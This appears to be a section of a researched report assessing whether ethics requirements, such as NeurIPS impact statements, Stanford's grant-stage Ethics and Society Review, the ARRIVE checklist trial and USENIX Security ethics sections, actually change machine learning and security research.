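The 2024 NeurIPS checklist trial recorded changes in authors' answers but did not follow the authors into later projects. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors changed answers on 22 papers between two uses of the AI assistant, usually only one answer per paper. Authors revised their justifications more extensively, with 35 of the 39 who made revisions changing more than six of the 15 justifications.

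### Leaving a field over its harms

The best-known case of a machine learning researcher giving up a field is that of Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a popular system for detecting objects in images quickly. His decision became public because of the NeurIPS rule. In a Twitter discussion of the new requirement in February 2020, Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student, suggested that it might help authors realise whether their work was worth submitting. Roger Grosse, a professor in Toronto, asked for an example of research that someone should hold back for this reason.

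Joseph Redmon said he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military applications and threats to privacy, although he loved the work, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). He also argued that nobody would develop facial recognition if enough researchers thought about its broader impact. Grosse thought that predicting social effects was a job for specialists, but Redmon called this a bad argument for researchers not to think about them.

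The NeurIPS requirement cannot have been the cause, because Redmon had already stopped when NeurIPS announced it. His doubts had begun at least two years earlier. In *ImportAI 88*, Clark (2018) quoted the report on YOLO's third version, in which the researchers asked what people would do with such detectors. They joked that the technology was in good hands at Google and Facebook, which would never use it to harvest personal information. Redmon also raised his concerns in a 2018 TEDx talk, according to *Code No Evil*.

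The case supports part of the reasoning behind the requirement, since a leading researcher thought about the consequences of his work and gave it up. But he was responding to what he saw happening with his own system. A new author who has to imagine possible harms in a paragraph has much less evidence to work from.

Redmon later returned to computer vision but chose a different use for it. He now works at Ai2, a research institute, on computer vision for environmental and humanitarian groups. He co-wrote a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference and spoke at an ICLR workshop on AI and peace that year. A study that counted only whether people stopped publishing on computer vision would miss the change in how he uses it.

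One famous example is weak evidence of how often researchers change topic. Researchers who drop an idea often don't announce it, and those who do may have several reasons for dropping it. There appears to be no documented case of a researcher saying that a machine learning conference's impact statement led them to leave a field.

### Carrying flags to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors who resubmit a paper to disclose any earlier ethics flags, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reconsider them. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the previous review, its scores or the conference it came from.

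There is good reason for this secrecy. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial in which 133 inexperienced reviewers, mostly graduate students, each reviewed one of 19 papers. Reviewers who were told that a similar conference had already rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who were not told (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Experienced reviewers might be less affected, but inexperienced ones do much of the reviewing at large conferences.

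Rao, Payan and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025). When respondents ranked five concerns about publishing rejected papers and their reviews, 41 percent put bias against resubmissions first. About 30 percent said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish everything. A disclosure rule could likewise lead authors with flagged papers to choose conferences without one.

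Earlier experiments suggest that a voluntary rule would not work. Stelmakh and colleagues report that in 2020 ICFP, a programming conference, removed its option to upload past reviews because no author had used it the year before. Other conferences made disclosure compulsory. In 2020, NeurIPS required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to declare what they had changed, and the AI conference IJCAI made authors include the old reviews in full.

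A compulsory rule would still depend on authors' honesty, because most flags on papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML are not public. The three big machine learning conferences all use the same reviewing platform, OpenReview, so they could pass flags on automatically. AISTATS did something similar in 2017, when it shared reviews with some other conferences and showed them only to senior committee members. Authors could still avoid the flags by submitting to journals or conferences outside such an arrangement. One security researcher recalled a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

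Mistaken flags are a more serious problem, because a careless reviewer's objection would follow a paper from one conference to the next. Knowing that someone had already objected might also bias the independent ethics reviewer. Conferences could limit both risks by passing on only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. They would then miss real problems that no ethics reviewer had examined, but those problems don't get a second review now either.

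Even a well-designed rule would mainly help with problems that authors can fix between submissions, such as names in a dataset or unrestricted access to a model. It would give authors little reason to choose a different topic.

### Reviewing projects before they begin

Nishi and colleagues also propose an early ethics review that authors would have to pass before submitting a full paper. Reviewers could question the data collection and experimental design while authors could still change them. Of the two proposals, this one is more likely to influence what researchers study, because authors would have less finished work to lose.

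Two senior researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* remembered a voluntary service at security conferences that advised authors on ethical questions about their papers. The organisers ended it because few people used it and the authors who most needed advice might not have noticed that their work raised an ethical question. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees earlier, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the time.

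A compulsory early review would reach authors who see no problem with their work, but it would create an enormous workload. If every main-track submission to NeurIPS in 2025 had needed one, each of the 641 ethics reviewers would have had about 34 reviews to write, compared with the current limit of five papers. Many projects also change or fail before they become papers, and researchers often don't know at the start where they will submit. Funders are better placed to review plans because they see proposals before the work begins.

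A conference could make the task manageable by reviewing only some projects, such as those that collect new data about people or plan to release an easily misused model. Authors would have to recognise that their project qualified, so the criteria would need to be as concrete as "uses photographs of identifiable people". A general question about possible harm would miss the same authors who never thought to use the advice service.

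## What similar requirements have achieved

Stanford University withholds some AI grants until researchers have addressed the risks of their projects, and more than half of those who answered a survey said this had influenced their project's design. At NeurIPS, code sharing rose sharply in 2019, when the conference began to expect code without requiring it. By contrast, a randomised trial at a scientific journal found that a reporting checklist had almost no effect when nobody checked the answers.

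### Withholding money until researchers address the risks

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review projects before the work begins. Stanford has done something similar with grants since 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review covers proposals to the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), by the review's founders, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, describes the first year.

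Applicants submit a statement of one to several pages with their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain which design decisions apply those principles. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes the ones it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panelists comment on each proposal, and if they have concerns, the researchers must respond. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

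The founders added the part about design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Some NeurIPS authors did the same in 2020, but nobody asked them to revise their statements.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed-grant proposals, or 39 percent of the total, and eventually supported all 41.

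For one of the large projects, an AI tutoring system, the panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers, and whether a system trained to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing how well it worked for diverse groups of students. The second commitment amounts to a safety evaluation planned before the system existed. In another project, on sensing stress at work, the researchers agreed to explain their privacy protections in every paper they published, which is closer to disclosure than to evaluation.

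The panelists also raised new issues for 26 of the 35 seed proposals, even though the applicants had just written at least a page about risks.

### How much the Stanford projects changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received 26 responses from 23 projects. Fifteen respondents (58 percent) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project, although five agreed only "somewhat". Four of the six respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back agreed (67 percent), as did 11 of the other 20 (55 percent), so much of the reported influence seems to have come from writing the statement and reading the first comments.

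The founders also arranged interviews with 16 researchers, and these suggest a smaller effect. Only four could name something specific they had changed. One engineer said the team might "flip our whole research approach" to focus on privacy. Six others were too early in their work to point to a change but expected the review to shape it. Five saw no effect on their design, and one had already collected the data that the panelists asked about, so even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

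All of these results are self-reports. The founders didn't measure what researchers had planned beforehand, and some applicants chose this grant program because of the review. Nobody from 12 of the 35 projects responded. If one researcher from each had answered and none had felt any influence, the 58 percent would have fallen to about 40 percent. The figures can't be compared with the 17 percent of traced ICLR papers that had research changes, because Nishi and colleagues compared versions of papers instead of asking authors.

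Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024) reports that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, involving over $67 million in funding. Bias was a concern in 80 percent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent, whereas only 14 percent of the sampled NeurIPS statements from 2021 dealt with malicious users. Some of this gap may reflect the kinds of project HAI funds, but Stanford's figures also include risks that panelists raised. Stanford HAI also argued that the review influences researchers' later work, but gave no new survey results to support this.

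In one case, researchers who wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised, after reading the examples in the review's instructions, that people could use their tool to develop poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures, so the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for more advice. Stanford then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The instructions, the panel's reply and the review's early timing all seem to have helped, but the people who run the review chose this example, so it may not be typical.

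The process takes a lot of faculty time. In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the founders, called scaling it up the biggest challenge. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff could screen out about half of the proposals before faculty saw them. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a similar arrangement in the European Union's Horizon 2020 research program, where all applicants filled in an ethics checklist. At the European Research Council, part of the program, staff generally looked first at proposals that raised no immediate issues, and two or more outside experts screened those that needed it.

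### Why code is easier to check than foresight

In 2019, NeurIPS told authors that it expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reported that 74.4 percent of papers had code by the final version, up from less than 50 percent the year before.

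The policy may not have caused the whole increase, because code sharing was already becoming more common and there was no comparison group. At ICML, which encouraged code that year and promised to consider it in decisions, 67 percent of final papers included code. Authors may also have had an incentive to share code, since NeurIPS papers submitted with it tended to get higher scores.

NeurIPS could also check authors' claims. About 40 percent said they had provided code with their initial submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those papers. For the rest, the authors may have been wrong or the reviewers may have overlooked the code. After the final deadline, volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to try to reproduce the results of 173 papers.

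A reader can check that code exists by following a link, and that it works by running it. Checking whether authors have thought properly about harm is much harder. A reviewer of a paper on imitating voices can see that it mentions telephone fraud, but can't tell whether the authors missed something worse without working out the possible harms independently. Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle the question either, because if no fraud follows, the warning may have been mistaken, or banks may have read it and improved their defenses.

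Sharing code also takes little effort, because the authors have already written it. Consent forms and safety tests may not exist when a paper is finished, and adding them then is harder than adding a link.

Answers to some questions about harm are nearly as easy to check as code. A reviewer can look up whether a dataset's creators have withdrawn it. If the voice researchers reported how often their fakes got past a bank's verification system, others could repeat the test. A conference that wanted verifiable answers would do better to ask for information like this than for a general discussion of consequences.

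Even so, code sharing is only a first step towards better research. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the 2019 program had improved the quality of papers. It also included a compulsory reproducibility checklist, which 34 percent of reviewers found useful. On the checklist, authors said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics in 87 percent of submissions but, puzzlingly, considered error bars irrelevant in 36 percent.

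### A randomised trial of a checklist

The best evidence about checklists comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines list what scientists should report about animal experiments, such as how they chose the number of animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a checklist would get authors to follow the guidelines.

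The journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to its normal process or to a group whose authors had to complete the checklist and give the page where they had reported each item. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Trained assessors, who did not know which group each paper came from, then compared the 672 accepted papers with the guidelines.

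No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper in the checklist group met 39.5 percent of the relevant items, compared with 36.8 percent in the other group. Reporting improved significantly on only one of the 38 items, the animals' living conditions, such as food, temperature and lighting. The share of papers that described these conditions rose from 52.1 to 74.1 percent.

Authors completed the form for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, but nobody at the journal compared the forms with the manuscripts. The few papers that still lacked a completed form after a reminder went on to peer review anyway, so the requirement was largely unenforced.

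The one clear improvement was in something authors could easily add from memory or laboratory records. After the experiment, they can't hide from the person measuring the results which animals received a treatment. The share of papers that reported this precaution was almost the same with the checklist (19.2 percent) as without it (18.8 percent). More papers in the checklist group stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random (41.5 against 29.1 percent), though a statement that they had not would also have counted. Hair and colleagues did not test this difference formally.

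The checklist might have worked better with enforcement. Hair and colleagues cite studies of Nature journals, which required authors to complete a different checklist when they first revised their papers. Reporting improved more at these journals than at comparable ones. However, the studies were not randomised, and authors who have reached the revision stage at a Nature journal have a strong incentive to cooperate. Hair and colleagues also suggest focusing on fewer items, partly because their own assessors often disagreed about whether a paper had met a given item.

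The trial measured reporting on animal research, so it is only indirect evidence about impact checklists. But questions about effects on society are harder than those about animal research, which authors can mostly answer, so an impact form that nobody checks seems unlikely to do better.

### Compulsory ethics sections in computer security

Computer security researchers sometimes break into systems or study stolen data, so their conferences have had to deal with research that could cause harm. In one controversial case, University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without asking its developers. A leading security conference accepted their paper in 2021. The next year, that conference and USENIX Security, another leading conference, set up ethics committees.

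USENIX Security then required an ethics section in every paper for 2025. The interview study *Reflection, Education, Consistency* gives a main reason for requiring one. In one interviewee's experience, the worst problems are in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable", so voluntary sections miss these authors. The founders of Stanford's review similarly made it compulsory because they thought optional advice would reach only people who already cared.

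The organisers required an ethics section and gave authors an extra page for it. In the first cycle, they rejected over 20 percent of submissions, mostly for omitting the section. Authors who lost a submission this way are unlikely to omit it again, but they faced no such penalty for writing a poor one.

Some authors still didn't know what to write. Interviewees said some work may need little ethical discussion, such as cryptography, analysis of code on a researcher's own computer and papers that summarise existing knowledge. Half of the 20 interviewees also said that conferences changed their guidelines from year to year. This uncertainty helps explain why some authors copied the section or left it to a language model. One senior researcher expected such vagueness to go away as reviewers commented on it.

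Several interviewees wanted a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, combined with space for open answers, although checklist answers can also be vague. USENIX Security's guidelines for 2026 have four key questions: who could be affected, how, what the researchers did about it, and why they decided to go ahead. The last question requires authors to justify doing the research at all, which NeurIPS and ICML do not generally ask them to do.

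Security conferences also have a more concrete rule that researchers who find a flaw in software should normally tell its maker before they publish, so that the maker can fix it. Interviewees thought their field had the most experience with this kind of disclosure and could have the most rules about it. Authors who haven't yet told the maker can often still do so while their paper is under review, whereas it is too late by then to undo mistreatment of participants.

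The study searched papers from the four leading security conferences for ethics-related vocabulary and found it in 22.3 percent of those published in 2024, compared with almost none for most of the 2000s. This increase came before any of the four required an ethics section in every paper. Public controversies, ethics committees and more research involving people could all have contributed. The study did not measure whether compulsory sections changed research.

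### Timing, sanctions, questions and checks

| Requirement | When it applies | Sanction | What researchers provide | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | Before funding | No money until the review is complete | Risks and design decisions to reduce them | A faculty panel |
| NeurIPS code policy, 2019 | By the final version | None | Code | Reviewers and readers |
| ARRIVE checklist at PLOS ONE | On submission | A reminder | Page numbers for each item | Nobody |
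| Ethics section at USENIX Security, 2025 | On submission | Rejection if missing | A discussion of ethics | Reviewers, and an ethics committee if they flag the paper |

These requirements differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature, but comparing them still makes some explanations more plausible than others.

Most NeurIPS authors shared code without facing a sanction, so one doesn't seem necessary when a request is clear, takes little effort and is easy to verify. Some security authors who risked rejection still wrote vague sections, so a sanction doesn't guarantee careful work either. Sanctions seem most useful for getting authors to do something specific that they would otherwise skip. At Stanford, the threat was mostly delay. The panel never refused its support in the first year, but researchers couldn't spend any money until they had satisfied the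 panel.

The case for checking answers is stronger, because the ARRIVE trial was randomised and shows how little a form can do when its answers aren't checked. However, the trial had no third group with checked forms, so it can't show how much checking would have helped.

Early review matters most if the aim is to change the research and not just the paper. The tutoring team could still plan tests and choose a design, while an author at a conference deadline mostly has to describe work already done. But Stanford has not published figures on how many teams kept their promises. In 2021, the program's founders were arranging for researchers to report back each year with their grant reports, which would help to check this.

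The NeurIPS question on broader impacts has few of these advantages, because it is broad, hard to check and mostly carries no penalty. The question on safeguards is more specific, and a reviewer could at least check whether anyone can download a dangerous model.

### Did NeurIPS inspire stronger reviews elsewhere?

A conference might influence research indirectly by setting an example that leads companies and universities to review their own projects. In 2022, the NeurIPS ethics review chairs, Luccioni and colleagues, wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched similar efforts, "citing the NeurIPS ethics review process as an impetus". They did not link to any statement from the three institutions or say how much NeurIPS had influenced them.

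Other evidence only partly supports the chairs. Microsoft set up its research ethics review program in 2013, according to Bernstein and colleagues, seven years before NeurIPS had an ethics review. The chairs may have meant a later process at Microsoft, but they did not name one. Stanford's review began in the same year as the broader-impact requirement, and NeurIPS may have created interest in the subject there. However, Bernstein and colleagues, who founded the Stanford review, wrote that it drew inspiration from the Microsoft program. They called conference requirements "worthwhile" but objected that these apply only at the end of the research.

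The influence of NeurIPS on other conferences is much clearer. *Atomist or Holist* (2022) reports that impact statements and expert ethics reviews are spreading to other conferences and journals "following the example of NeurIPS". ICML copied the 2020 NeurIPS section almost word for word. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which language-processing conferences use, is "largely based" on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

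ACL Rolling Review made some of the questions more concrete. For example, authors must state whether they discussed how they checked their data for offensive content and for information that identifies people. ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions that systematically leave out both the relevant section numbers and a justification, but it accepts a "no" with a proper explanation. Yet Jinnath and Zhao examined the answers for EMNLP 2025 and found many blank explanations and contradictions. Other conferences can adopt a checklist in a few weeks, but they may also adopt its weaknesses.

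People also carry ideas between institutions. Wortman Vaughan, one of the chairs behind the NeurIPS checklist, later helped Deng and colleagues design an impact assessment for industry researchers. The assessment drew on the checklist, among many other sources. The team asked 15 research interns at a large technology company to try it for a week on their current projects. The trial tested whether the assessment was usable and helpful, so it does not show that any company adopted it or that the interns changed their research.

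This indirect route could matter more than the statements themselves if it led large AI companies to review projects before approving them. Prunkl and colleagues hoped companies would respond to the risks named in impact statements, but a company with its own review wouldn't have to wait for a paper and could also examine work its researchers never submit to a conference. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie such a review to decisions about interns or permanent staff, as Stanford tied its own to grants.

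Stanford's program is too small to have this effect alone. If a quarter of its roughly 160 proposals led to a specific change, in line with the quarter of interviewees who reported one, the program would have changed about 40 projects in five years. A requirement at NeurIPS would match that in a single year if it directly affected one in 500 main-track submissions, based on the number submitted in 2025.

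Reviews at Microsoft and DeepMind could affect far more influential research, but there appear to be no published figures on how many projects they have changed. NeurIPS would also deserve credit only for reviews that would have been weaker or absent without its example. Internal proposals and minutes from 2020 and 2021 could show whether the people who set up these reviews had NeurIPS in mind, and whether they began planning them before the conference acted.
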